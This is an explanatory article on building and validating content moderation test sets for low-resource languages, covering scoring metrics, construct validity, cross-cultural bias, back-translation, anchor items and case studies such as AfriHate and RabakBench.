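# Building content moderation tests for low-resource languages: expert consultation, cultural grounding and translation

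## Testing automated moderation in languages with little data

Content moderation means deciding whether a post or message breaks a platform's rules, then taking it down, putting a warning over it, suspending the account, or doing nothing. Platforms increasingly leave these decisions to software, partly because there are so many posts and partly because the rules have grown so long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 in Meta's, more than a human moderator can comfortably apply to every post.

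To find out how often the software is wrong, developers or outside researchers run it on a test set, a collection of texts for which people have already settled the correct answers. English has many such sets, but most languages have none, or have one translated from English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that translated English tests poorly represent harms rooted in local culture. Some test builders have therefore brought in sociologists, linguists and other people who know the language and the place.

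### How a post gets its decision

The older kind of moderation software is a classifier trained on thousands of texts that people have marked as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never receives the written policy. It learns to separate safe from unsafe text from the examples alone, so developers have to retrain it when the rules change. These classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but they need a lot of labelled text.

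A guard model is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and developers often place it before or after a chatbot. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a typical one, which takes text and an optional custom policy and returns a safe or unsafe label with a list of the categories violated. Guard models differ in where their rules come from. The comparison in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) includes one model with a built-in policy and several that apply whatever policy the operator puts in the prompt.

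An operator can also give a general language model the written policy and ask it to judge each post, instead of using a specialised model. Majumdar and colleagues found that when they added specific rules and exceptions to a policy that had only category names and definitions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their judgments came closer to those of human reviewers.

Real systems combine these methods. OpenAI uses small classifiers to flag content that might be a problem, then has a slower reasoning model review it against the policy. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. Few languages have that many good examples. A written policy could help because it needs none, but testing in Bengali is the only way to know whether a model applies an English policy properly to Bengali posts.

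The companies' ambitions run well ahead of such tests. Meta (2026) puts the reach of its newer enforcement systems at languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, while employees quoted by bdnews24.com (2026), in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, complain that automated tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. (The company replies that in its tests the new systems make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, on average.)

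### How a test set scores the system

A test item is a text paired with the answer counted as correct, called the gold label. Human annotators usually set this label. For their test, Majumdar and colleagues had two team members separately judge each of 4,000 Bluesky posts, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

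The tester runs every text through the system and compares each decision with the gold label. Suppose the set has 1,000 posts and 50 are hateful. The system catches 40 of those and wrongly flags 60 harmless posts.

| | System flags the post | System leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (50 posts) | 40 | 10 |
| Not hateful (950 posts) | 60 | 890 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved it: 40 out of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the system caught: 40 out of 50, or 80%. Each of the 60 harmless posts that it flagged is a false positive, and in practice each is somebody's legitimate post hidden or removed. The F1 score combines precision and recall in a single number:

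F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2 ≈ 0.53

An ordinary average of 40% and 80% would be 60%. F1 is lower because it is always closer to the lower of the two figures when they differ, so a system can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. Plain accuracy doesn't prevent this. The system in the example gets 930 of 1,000 posts right, while a system that never flagged anything would get 950 right.

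Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts unsafe. Bluesky's own moderation had a precision of 100% and a recall of 12%, for an F1 of 0.22. Every post it flagged was unsafe, but it missed nearly nine in ten unsafe posts. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full written policy, had a precision of 55% and a recall of 67%, for an F1 of 0.60. Llama Guard, the guard model they tested, had an F1 of only 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Because the sample contained only 27 unsafe posts, one post changes recall by almost four percentage points, so small gaps between systems mean little.

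Three properties of the test set can change these numbers even if the system stays the same. The first is the share of hateful posts. If half of the 1,000 posts in the worked example were hateful, and the system caught hateful posts and wrongly flagged others at the same rates as before, its precision would rise from 40% to about 93%. Test builders often include, for good reasons, a much higher share of hateful posts than a platform would see, but precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision on live traffic.

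The gold labels matter just as much. If 10 of the 60 false positives were in fact hateful, in a regional idiom that the annotators did not recognise, the corrected set would have 60 hateful posts. The system would have caught 50 of them, and its F1 would rise from 0.53 to about 0.63.

Averaging scores across languages can hide a failure in one of them. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) re-examined published scores for how harmless chatbots' answers were in ten languages. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69 out of 100 but scored 18 in Bengali. These scores are for chatbots, but an average can hide a moderation system's failures in the same way.

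### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language can have many speakers. Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, although it has about 230 million native speakers. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) distinguish three shortages that people tend to group together under the term.

Data scarcity is a lack of text for training a model. Researchers usually measure it by a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or by its number of Wikipedia articles. Bengali is low-resource in this sense because it has little digital text despite its many speakers.

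Evaluation scarcity is a lack of tests made for a language. Bengali has more of these tests than its low-resource label suggests. Mustafa and Wu place it with Arabic and Indonesian among the languages that have the most natively written safety tests, while the languages of Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and the languages of much of sub-Saharan Africa still largely lack them.

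Institutional scarcity means that a language has few research groups and few people trained to label text, and that its speakers have little say in how others design the tests. It is probably a large part of why only some languages have tests, since the well-served languages tend to be those in which an institution chose to invest. Having more web pages in a language will not lead to a test set if nobody has the money or staff to write one.

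The shortage of tests is especially severe for safety. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks (published test sets or collections of them) covering 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 low-resource languages typically had tests for one to three, mostly translation and simple classification. Mustafa and Wu searched for safety tests and found 27, seven of which focus on low-resource languages. The audit's description of safety coverage for these languages as "effectively nonexistent" is therefore a little too strong, because its sample consists largely of general-purpose tests.

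Claims of coverage also need checking language by language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited what some twenty resources covering Hausa, Swahili or French contained for each language. Actual coverage routinely fell far short of what was advertised, and material that was reviewed by native speakers and not machine-translated was disproportionately missing for the lower-resource languages.

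### Four ways to obtain a test item

Take a mild English item: "Old people drive so slowly they'd be late for their own Thanksgiving dinner." A tester wants a Bengali item that does the same job, which is to check whether a system notices a jibe at the elderly. (English stands in for the Bengali below.)

Literal translation keeps the meaning and references of the source, so the Bengali sentence still has slow old drivers and a Thanksgiving dinner in it. A reader in Dhaka could understand it but would be unlikely to see it in a real post. Literal translations also tend to contain what linguists call translationese, phrasing that follows the source language and that native speakers would not naturally use.

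Localisation changes the names, references, idiom or register of an existing item but keeps the rest, including the English author's underlying idea, as in "Old people drive so slowly they'd be late for their own Eid lunch." Even this small change requires a decision, since a localiser in Kolkata might well prefer Durga Puja to Eid. Mustafa and Wu give the example of a dataset whose builders replaced the American Social Security number with Aadhaar, India's identity number, but kept the original list of harms.

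Transcreation means rewriting the item freely so that it has the same effect in the new setting. The version "Send Grandfather for the tickets and the ferry will leave without all of us" drops the car and the holiday but keeps the mockery of slowness.

Native authorship produces test items without an English source. A Bengali speaker writes down what people say when they mock the elderly, or collects examples from real posts. The mockery may be about meddling in marriages rather than slowness. Items written this way are the most likely to resemble what a moderator will see. However, they have no English counterparts, so the tester can no longer compare a system's verdicts in the two languages item by item, which is translation's main advantage besides its low price.

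Many test sets mix these methods. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 25 combine native, translated or machine-generated text. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LinguaSafe, which combines translated, transcreated and natively written prompts in 12 languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each dataset separately and found that 56% were translated from English, 36% were natively written and 8% were partly adapted. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) experimentally compares literal and culturally localised prompts in the same language.

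Local content and native authorship are easy to confuse. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that a natively written test can be culturally shallow, for instance if it consists of trivia questions drawn from Wikipedia, and that a transcreated one can reflect local life well. Because the two usually go together in practice, it is hard to tell from existing test sets which one affects the results. Whether consulting experts helps is a separate question, since a speaker can write items without a sociologist's advice and a sociologist can improve a set of translations.

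### Where an expert can change a test

Between the first plan and the finished set, test builders take a series of decisions, and an outside expert can alter any of them:

- the definition of harm, including the harm taxonomy, the list of categories of harmful content that the test covers. Builders who borrow an American company's list also borrow its omissions;
- the protected groups, meaning the groups that the test's definition of hate speech covers. A religious minority or a caste that is a daily target in one country may be unknown to a developer in another;
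- the abilities tested. A test might check whether a system can tell a slur from a quotation that condemns it, or whether it copes with code-switching, the mixing of languages within a conversation or sentence;
- the wording of each item, down to whether anyone under forty would put it that way;
- the slurs. Yong and colleagues note that in Southeast Asia "banana" is a term of abuse for people of Asian descent who have, in the speaker's view, taken on Western ways. No dictionary-based list of offensive words would be likely to include it;
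- the gold labels, especially for items whose offensiveness depends on who is speaking to whom;
- the items to throw away, because they are unnatural, ambiguous or make no sense in the language.

The number of these decisions an expert influences depends on their role. Annotators label finished items using finished guidelines. They can report that a sentence makes no sense, but they cannot add a group that the developers overlooked. Consultants answer the developers' questions, for example about slurs or protected groups, and the developers decide what to do with the answers. Co-designers share in the decisions, starting with what the test should measure. Mustafa and Wu grade benchmarks on a similar scale, from no community involvement, through some review by native speakers, to participatory design throughout.

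One project may involve people in more than one of these roles. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) asked experts in sociology and linguistics to suggest protected groups for *SEAHateCheck*, their hate speech test in Southeast Asian languages, and hired native speakers to label the items. Most published tests provide less information about the people involved. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only 8 of their 51 benchmarks report anything about the annotators' backgrounds, such as where they came from, and only 17 disclose their pay. The phrase "validated by native speakers" may mean that speakers helped design the test over a year or that they spent an afternoon checking items.

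## What makes a moderation test valid in another culture

A system with 80% recall on a Bengali test set caught 80% of the hate speech in that set. People usually want to conclude something broader, for instance that the system catches 80% of the hate speech that Bengali speakers post. Validity concerns whether the test result supports that conclusion. Psychologists studied validity for decades before moderation software existed, because they also couldn't directly measure what they were testing, such as intelligence or anxiety.

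A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, so a tester has to infer it from something observable. A system's ability to recognise hate speech is a construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this idea to research on automated decisions. They distinguish the construct from its operationalisation, the concrete measurement that stands in for it, and trace many unfair outcomes to a mismatch between the two. One of their examples is software that selects US patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes were meant for the people with the greatest needs, but the software predicted costs. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs, and only 18% of the patients that one model selected were Black.

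A translated English test is a proxy for Bengali hate speech. It is related to actual Bengali hate speech and much easier to obtain, but it can be biased in a way that nobody notices.

### Content, criterion and construct validity

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover the construct. A hate speech test has it if the items include the kinds of hate speech that people in the place actually post, in roughly the right proportions. Criterion validity is the degree to which the test's scores agree with an independent outcome that matters. To check it, human reviewers could review a random sample of live posts and see whether the systems that did best on the test also made the fewest mistakes on those posts. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take its scores to represent.

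Testers traditionally treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate, interchangeable kinds of evidence. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Messick treated the first two as part of construct validity, because both help establish what a score means. He also held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, so a test can support one conclusion but not another. Mustafa and Wu argue that translated safety tests largely measure how much of the behaviour a model learned in well-resourced languages carries over to others. A Bengali translation of an English test may be valid for that purpose but still be poor evidence of what a system would catch in Dhaka.

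Comparing tests with each other can provide evidence of validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two classic requirements. Tests of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that construct from others (discriminant validity). Two Bengali hate speech tests should therefore rank systems in a similar order, and that order shouldn't simply reflect how fluent the systems are in Bengali. But tests can also agree because they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that criminal risk scores that use arrests as a proxy for crimes would probably correlate with each other for this reason. Two test sets translated from English could also agree because of flaws they share.

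*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, often those for qualities like "harmlessness". Only 53% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers also found frequent convenience sampling, which means using whatever items are at hand. Their example is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger ones. An English hate speech set is also a convenience sample when the target is hate speech in Bengali.

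### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

One of the two threats to construct validity that Messick named is construct underrepresentation, which means that a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. For example, Yong and colleagues recorded "banana" as a term of abuse in Southeast Asia. A moderation system that interprets the word only as the fruit would leave up the post "Don't bother asking her, she's a banana". A test made up of translated English items does not include such a sentence, so this failure would not lower the system's score.

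Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something other than what the test is meant to measure. The literal Bengali version of the joke about old people driving late to Thanksgiving dinner is so odd that a system might miss the insult, though it would have caught a natural Bengali jibe at the elderly. Messick calls this irrelevant difficulty. Irrelevant easiness can occur when a translator who doesn't know the current insult for a group uses a dictionary slur that every keyword filter already contains, so the system passes an item that should have been hard.

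Deciding what knowledge is irrelevant to a test takes judgment. If a post taunts a minority with only the date of a massacre, a system can't recognise the threat without knowing some history. Although needing that knowledge would distort scores on a reading comprehension test, it is part of what a moderation test should measure, because a human moderator in that country would need it too.

A small calculation shows how much underrepresentation can matter. Suppose 60% of the hate speech in a language takes forms also found in English, and a system catches 90% of it. The other 40% takes local forms, and the system catches 40% of it. (The figures are invented.)

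True recall = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70

A translated test contains only the shared forms, so it gives a recall of 90%, which is 20 points too high. This error is the share of local forms multiplied by the gap between the two catch rates, 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.4). It is close to zero if there are hardly any local forms, or if the system catches them about as often as the shared ones.

The translated test can also rank systems incorrectly. A second system that catches 80% of the shared forms and 75% of the local ones has a true recall of 78%, which makes it the better choice, but the test would score it ten points below the first.

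Irrelevant difficulty can hide the problem. If clumsy translation lowered the first system's catch rate on the shared forms from 90% to 70%, the test would give the correct overall figure by accident, and improving the translations would make the estimate worse. Collecting local items does not fix the error by itself. If 80% of the hateful items in a test took local forms, measured recall would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%, which is as far below the true figure as the translated test's result is above it. The tester has to either know roughly how common the local forms are or report the two catch rates separately.

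### Three kinds of bias

Cross-cultural psychologists met these problems when they took questionnaires and intelligence tests abroad. They call a test biased when a difference in scores does not correspond to a difference in what the test is meant to measure. In *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment*, van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997) give the example of the question "What is the capital of Poland?" As a measure of general geographical knowledge, it favours pupils in central Europe over pupils in Australia. They stress that bias depends on which groups are compared, so a test may be biased when it compares Germans with Japanese but not when it compares Germans with Danes. Similarly, an English moderation test that is still valid after translation into Dutch may not be valid in Bengali.

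A test has construct bias when the concept it measures differs between cultural groups, or when the groups express that concept through different behaviour. For example, filial piety, or being a good son or daughter, involves more obligations in Chinese societies than in Western ones. A questionnaire based on the Western idea will miss some of these obligations, such as readiness to support one's parents financially in old age. A hate speech test has the same defect in India if its list of protected groups omits caste.

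Method bias comes from the way people are tested, and tends to shift all the scores together. Scottish children did better than Zambian children at sorting photographs of animals and vehicles, but the two groups did equally well at sorting miniature models. In another experiment, British children were better at copying patterns with pencil and paper, while Zambian children were better at copying them with iron wire, which many Zambian boys made toys from. A moderation test could have method bias if all its items used standard Bengali spelling and script while many users typed Bengali in Latin letters.

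Item bias, which psychologists also call differential item functioning, occurs when test-takers from two groups do equally well overall but have different chances of getting a particular item right. The most common check, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, sorts people into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. When the test-takers are software, the two groups can be the same systems working in two languages. If systems with similar totals pass most items about equally often in English and Bengali, but pass one item 80% of the time in English and 30% in Bengali, that item should be reviewed. The statistic doesn't distinguish a mistranslation from a reference that means nothing in Bengali.

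Checking for item bias also can't reveal what a test leaves out. Van de Vijver and Tanzer warn that it gives no protection against construct or method bias, and removing suspect items can make a test too narrow. In one study of American and Nigerian students, the researchers had to drop 24 of an intelligence test's 46 items because they were biased or did not fit the statistical model. Removing items from a moderation test in this way could eliminate those whose meaning depends on the culture.

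### Why back-translation misses errors

Builders of translated tests often rely on back-translation. One person translates the items into the new language, a second translates them back without seeing the originals, and the builder, who may not read the language, compares the two English versions. *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) made the method famous with an experiment in which 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, working in ten languages, translated or back-translated six essays.

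Brislin was already aware that a match between the original English and the back-translation might not prove much. Both translators may share a habit, such as always exchanging "friend" for "amigo" and back, even where the words don't mean quite the same. A capable back-translator can also make sense of a poor translation and correct its faults in the English, which hides them. And a translation that copies the structure of the English is easy to translate back, however strange it is to read. For example, if a translator renders "They breed like rabbits" word for word in a language whose speakers don't associate rabbits with breeding, the back-translation will match the original even though the translated item has lost the insult.

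A translation can also make an item easier. Van de Vijver and Tanzer cite a test question that asks where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish version used "swimming feet", which gives away the answer. They note that back-translation would probably not have exposed this, because the Swedish is correct. They see more promise in a committee whose members know the language, the culture and the subject of the test. Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation*, compared back-translation with direct checks by native speakers on a translated survey. Back-translation found some problems, but it missed many others and raised many false alarms.

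Professional standards require much more than a faithful translation, and a back-translation could satisfy only a small part of them. The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), from the International Test Commission, contain 18 guidelines. Three cover conditions to meet before the work starts, five cover the development of the new version, and four cover its confirmation. The rest deal with administration, scoring and documentation.

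### Does harm itself vary?

Anthropologists and psychologists distinguish between etic and emic approaches to studying a culture. An etic approach applies the same categories everywhere so that an outsider can compare places. An emic approach starts with the categories people in one place use themselves. A moderation team takes an etic approach when it writes one list of harms for all countries. It takes an emic approach when it asks people in Jakarta what counts as an attack there and builds the list from their answers.

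Researchers can combine local and cross-cultural approaches. Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe a survey of values that was based entirely on Chinese ideas and then run in 22 countries. Three of the four dimensions it found resembled those from an earlier survey built on Western ideas. The fourth, which the researchers called Confucian work dynamism, had no equivalent in the earlier survey and correlated strongly with economic growth.

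Moderation tests need to be local because people express hatred differently in different places. This argument doesn't depend on harm being relative, so that what is hateful in one country is fine in another. A platform can have the same rule everywhere against calling people subhuman because of their religion, and still need a local speaker to identify which references to animals, foods or historical events convey that insult in Sinhala. This is a factual question, and linguists and sociologists have evidence about it.

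Whether mocking a religion, as opposed to its believers, should count as hate speech is a different sort of question. People who understand the same post in the same way may disagree about it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that researchers often present disagreements about values as if they were disagreements about measurement, which makes them harder for the people affected to join. Better translation won't settle whether blasphemy is hate speech. The test builder has to choose a definition and state it, and an expert's knowledge of local usage gives them no special authority over that choice. There is also a danger in deferring to local opinion, since the people consulted may belong to a majority that sees nothing wrong with its way of talking about a minority. (Annotators disagree for both kinds of reason, which makes their labels hard to interpret.)

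### The argument for native items

Written out step by step, the argument for building tests in the target language runs as follows:

1. The score should show what share of the hate speech posted in the language a system would catch.
2. Some of that hate speech takes forms that English lacks.
3. A translated test contains few of these forms, or none.
4. Systems catch local forms at a different rate from shared ones, probably a lower rate.
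5. A translated test therefore gives the wrong recall.
6. People who write or collect items in the language will include the local forms in roughly the right proportion.
7. Test builders should therefore use native items.

The starting point is hard for a platform or a regulator to reject, but someone who only wants to know whether a model's English training carries over can reject it, and a translated test may be enough for them.

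Local forms of hate speech clearly exist, as "banana" shows, but their share of all hate speech is an empirical question and surely differs between languages. Literally translated tests lack these forms almost by definition. This is less true of transcreation, because a translator who is free to adapt the text can replace an English insult with a local one. However, this only works where the English set already has an item to adapt, and rewording an item about race won't produce one about caste.

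The lower catch rate is plausible because most safety training is in English, but a large model may have read plenty of local abuse, and only experiments can show how big the gap is. The case for local content is strong, but it is less certain how best to get it. The weakest step is the assumption about native authors. People asked to invent hateful posts may produce clichés or compete to be obscure, and either way the mixture will be wrong. Collecting real posts at random would be safer, but where unsafe posts are as rare as they were on Bluesky, annotators would have to read a great many to find a few hundred hateful ones.

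### The case for identical items

Suppose a system has a recall of 85% on a native Bengali test and 70% on a native Swahili one. The system may be worse at Swahili, or the Swahili test may have harder items. Translating both tests from the same English set seems to rule out the second explanation, which is the best argument for translating.

Van de Vijver and Tanzer make the point precise by distinguishing levels of equivalence. Construct equivalence means that two tests measure the same thing, though perhaps on unrelated scales. With measurement unit equivalence the units match but the zero points differ, as in Celsius and Kelvin, so a tester can compare changes but not the readings themselves. With scalar equivalence the zero points match as well, and a score of 70 means the same in both groups. Their three options for taking a test abroad correspond roughly to ways of building a moderation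 test:

| Option | Closest counterpart in moderation | What a tester can compare across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Literal translation of every item | Total scores, provided there is no bias of any kind |
| Adaptation | A mixture of translated, localised and new items | Scores on the common items, or on all items with statistical linking |
| Assembly | A new, natively written test | Whether the tests measure the same construct, but not the scores |

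The proviso about bias is hard to meet. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about a hundred language models translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge and checked whether the same items were hard in every language. On the mathematics problems, the order of difficulty agreed fairly well between German and Russian (a correlation of 0.72) and poorly between French and Telugu (0.19). They traced much of this variation in order to particular items. Items in science and medicine kept their order better than items in business, the humanities and the social sciences, so moderation items about insults are unlikely to keep their order better than arithmetic items do.

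Whether scores must be comparable across languages also depends on the decision. A company choosing between two systems for Bangladesh can run both on the same Bengali test and doesn't need a Swahili score. A regulator who asks whether Bengali and Swahili speakers get equal protection needs to compare the two languages, but the tests don't need identical items. If each test is a representative sample of the hate speech in its language, the regulator can compare the recall figures directly, because people are less protected when the hate speech in their language is harder to recognise. Identical items matter when a developer wants to know why the figures differ, and in particular whether the model's command of Swahili explains the difference.

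*Culture is Everywhere* (2025) argues that checking whether performance stays the same across languages treats language as a mere constraint and obscures the cultural information in it, although equal performance remains an important goal. Language is also a poor proxy for culture because many cultures can share one language, so a single set of Bengali items, whether written in Bengali or translated, may not suit both Dhaka and Kolkata.

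### Shared anchors with local items

A test can include both kinds of item, with a block of anchor items shared by all the languages and a separate block of local items for each. Suppose a system catches 80% of the hateful anchor items in both Bengali and Swahili, but only 65% of the local Bengali items and 45% of the local Swahili ones. Its general command of the two languages looks similar, and the difference lies in the local material.

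Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, turns this into a common scale. The simplest version gives every test-taker an ability and every item a difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If translation makes the item one unit harder, the chance falls to about 27%. The anchor items fix the scale, so the tester can place each language's local items on it, even though no two languages share any local items.

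*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a translated test of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. In its statistical model, the difficulty of a prompt in a given language is the sum of its difficulty in English, a general difficulty for the language, and a shift specific to that prompt in that language. The data alone can't separate the last two, because adding one unit to the general difficulty of Swahili and subtracting one from the shift of every Swahili prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 of the 315 prompts as anchors and held their shifts close to zero. To choose the anchors, they discarded prompts that almost every chatbot passed or failed, then picked those that behaved most alike in English and the other languages.

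Anchor items are a good answer to the complaint that native sets can't be compared, but they have to be equally difficult in every language, apart from the language's general difficulty, and a moderation test may not meet that assumption. If poor translation made all the Swahili items harder, the anchors would still look stable relative to the rest, and the model would count the added difficulty as part of Swahili's general difficulty. A statistical search can't rule this out, so someone who knows both languages has to read the anchors.

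The anchors and the local items must also measure the same ability. Zhang and colleagues tested this for their prompts and found that a single underlying factor explained most of the pattern in the models' refusals. But all their prompts were translations, so the finding doesn't show that recognising a local slur draws on the same ability as recognising a translated threat. If these are separate abilities, scoring both kinds of item on one scale will give misleading results.

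Stable anchors are likely to be blunt items, such as open threats to burn down a group's houses, because subtle ones change between cultures. Van de Vijver and Tanzer warn that a small common set may cover the construct badly, so a comparison based on the anchors alone would have the same fault as the translated test. The method also needs many test-takers. Zhang and colleagues had 61 model configurations, some of them the same model at different settings, but someone comparing four moderation systems would have far too few for reliable estimates. They could still report the anchor and local scores side by side. But if the local Swahili items turned out harder, they could not tell from the anchors whether Swahili hate speech is harder to recognise or the test writers had picked unusually difficult examples.

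## Test sets written or gathered by local speakers and specialists

Anchor items can come from an English set, but local items need another source. Some test builders have searched social media for real posts. Others have asked native speakers to write prompts, or have taken their categories from a country's laws. Most have also used a language model for part of the work, so it matters who chose the categories, produced the items and set the gold labels.

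### Hateful tweets in fifteen African languages

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, gathered tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Tigrinya and isiZulu. Researchers from more than 20 institutions, many of them African, took part. Native speakers suggested search terms and labelled the tweets, and a native-speaking lead for each language checked the quality of the labels.

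The team needed local help even to find the tweets. Twitter's search tool supported only two of the languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team searched by keyword, hashtag, location and account. It asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial words, then gathered more from people of varied backgrounds through an anonymous form that social media influencers shared with their followers. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers found all the tweets by hand, partly by checking the accounts of public figures who often post abuse.

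Selecting tweets by keyword alone worked badly. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, and because of words like this, most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot were harmless. For Hausa and seven other languages, the team therefore had annotators pick out likely hateful or abusive tweets from a larger pool before others labelled them. Choosing keywords and labelling tweets also takes more than one native speaker, because a northerner might never think to list *aboki*, while a southerner might count every tweet containing it as abuse.

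The tweets contain material that no English source would supply. One in isiZulu warns dark-skinned people who like *amakwerekwere* films to stay away from eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban. *Amakwerekwere* is a contemptuous South African term for migrants from elsewhere in Africa. The English translation printed beside the tweet uses "foreigner movies", which loses the contempt, and nobody could restore it by translating that English back into isiZulu.

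Muhammad and colleagues also let annotators name politics as the target of a hateful tweet. Many platforms' hate speech rules leave out political allegiance, yet annotators chose it for 1,096 of the 1,268 hateful tweets in Kinyarwanda and 2,251 of the 2,940 in Tigrinya. A test with an imported list of protected groups would have dropped or miscategorized most of these tweets. Some would be hard to sort on any list. For example, a Twi tweet that annotators filed under politics also attacks an ethnic group, because it describes the Ewe members of a Ghanaian party as animals.

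These proportions don't show how common political hatred is. For Kinyarwanda, the team searched public figures' accounts, where politics is bound to come up, and for the other languages, the keywords shaped what it found. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias. The tweets are real, but a tester can't weight them to estimate recall on live traffic.

Chance-corrected agreement between annotators ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. Some of the high figures are probably due to the preselection, since people who search for hateful tweets tend to pick the obvious ones.

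A relatively small model trained on the labelled tweets in all 15 languages reached an average F1 of about 78%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, reached about 62% with no examples and 71% with 20. In Hausa, the trained model scored 78% and GPT-4o scored 59%. A current general model would probably do better than GPT-4o, so the result mainly shows that local labelled data was worth having at the time. Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models built on their data to remove posts automatically, and want native or near-native speakers to stay involved in the decisions.

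### Singlish posts and their translations

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe RabakBench, a test set from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design (*rabak* is a Singaporean word for something extreme). They took comments from local web forums in Singlish, an English-based creole that draws heavily on Hokkien, Malay and Tamil, and reworded some as requests to a chatbot. They also had language models write Singlish texts that would fool existing moderation tools, and a human reviewer removed those that made no sense or didn't fit local usage. This left 1,341 items.

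The set's local knowledge shows most clearly in the glossary the team wrote for its labelling models. One entry is *ceca*, a derogatory term for Indians. It is also the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, so it can appear in both a news report about tariffs and a racist post.

Six people fluent in Singlish labelled only 50 examples, and models labelled the whole set. To decide which models could stand in for people, Chua and colleagues left out one person at a time and checked whether a model's label was at least as close to the remaining five people's labels as the missing person's was. A model's score is the share of these comparisons that it wins or ties, averaged over the six people:

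score = (1/6) × (share against person 1 + … + share against person 6)

The three best of six candidate models then voted on every item. Their agreement with the human consensus was 0.68 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa.

This method extends six people's judgement to a large set with little human labelling, but 50 examples are less than 4% of that set. A model can match the panel on common cases and still misread the rare idioms that a Singlish test is meant to cover. Chua and colleagues explain that talk of jumping onto the track of the MRT, Singapore's metro, is a common way to express frustration, and they criticise guard models for flagging it as self-harm. But their instructions to the labelling models give "Fail exams again confirm jump down MRT track" as an example of self-harm. The gold labels therefore don't reflect the team's own understanding of the idiom, and a guard model that interprets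 it correctly could be marked wrong.

Only the Singlish text is local. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, translated all the items into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and the team copied the gold labels to the translations. Singapore-based language professionals helped by agreeing in workshops on 20 reference translations per language, which the model received as examples. They chose among machine versions or wrote their own. The Malay group kept only two of the machine versions. Its members replaced standard spellings with colloquial ones that sound similar, because correct spelling made the insults too polite.

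Chua and colleagues then ran 13 moderation systems on the four versions. The table gives the F1 scores of two guard models and the average marks that human raters gave a sample of the machine translations.

| | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.89% | 68.82% | 39.04% | 2.32% |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.04% | 82.47% | 84.28% | 83.26% |
| Translation quality (out of 5) | – | 3.83 | 4.09 | 2.49 |

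An F1 of 2.32% means that WildGuard caught only about 1% of the unsafe Tamil items. The quality of the translations may partly explain this, so the score may understate how well WildGuard can protect Tamil speakers. The raters gave the translations 2.49 out of 5, and gave the professionals' reference translations only 3.30. Chua and colleagues point out that there were just two Tamil raters, who may have been strict, and that many Hokkien and Malay words in Singlish have no Tamil equivalent.

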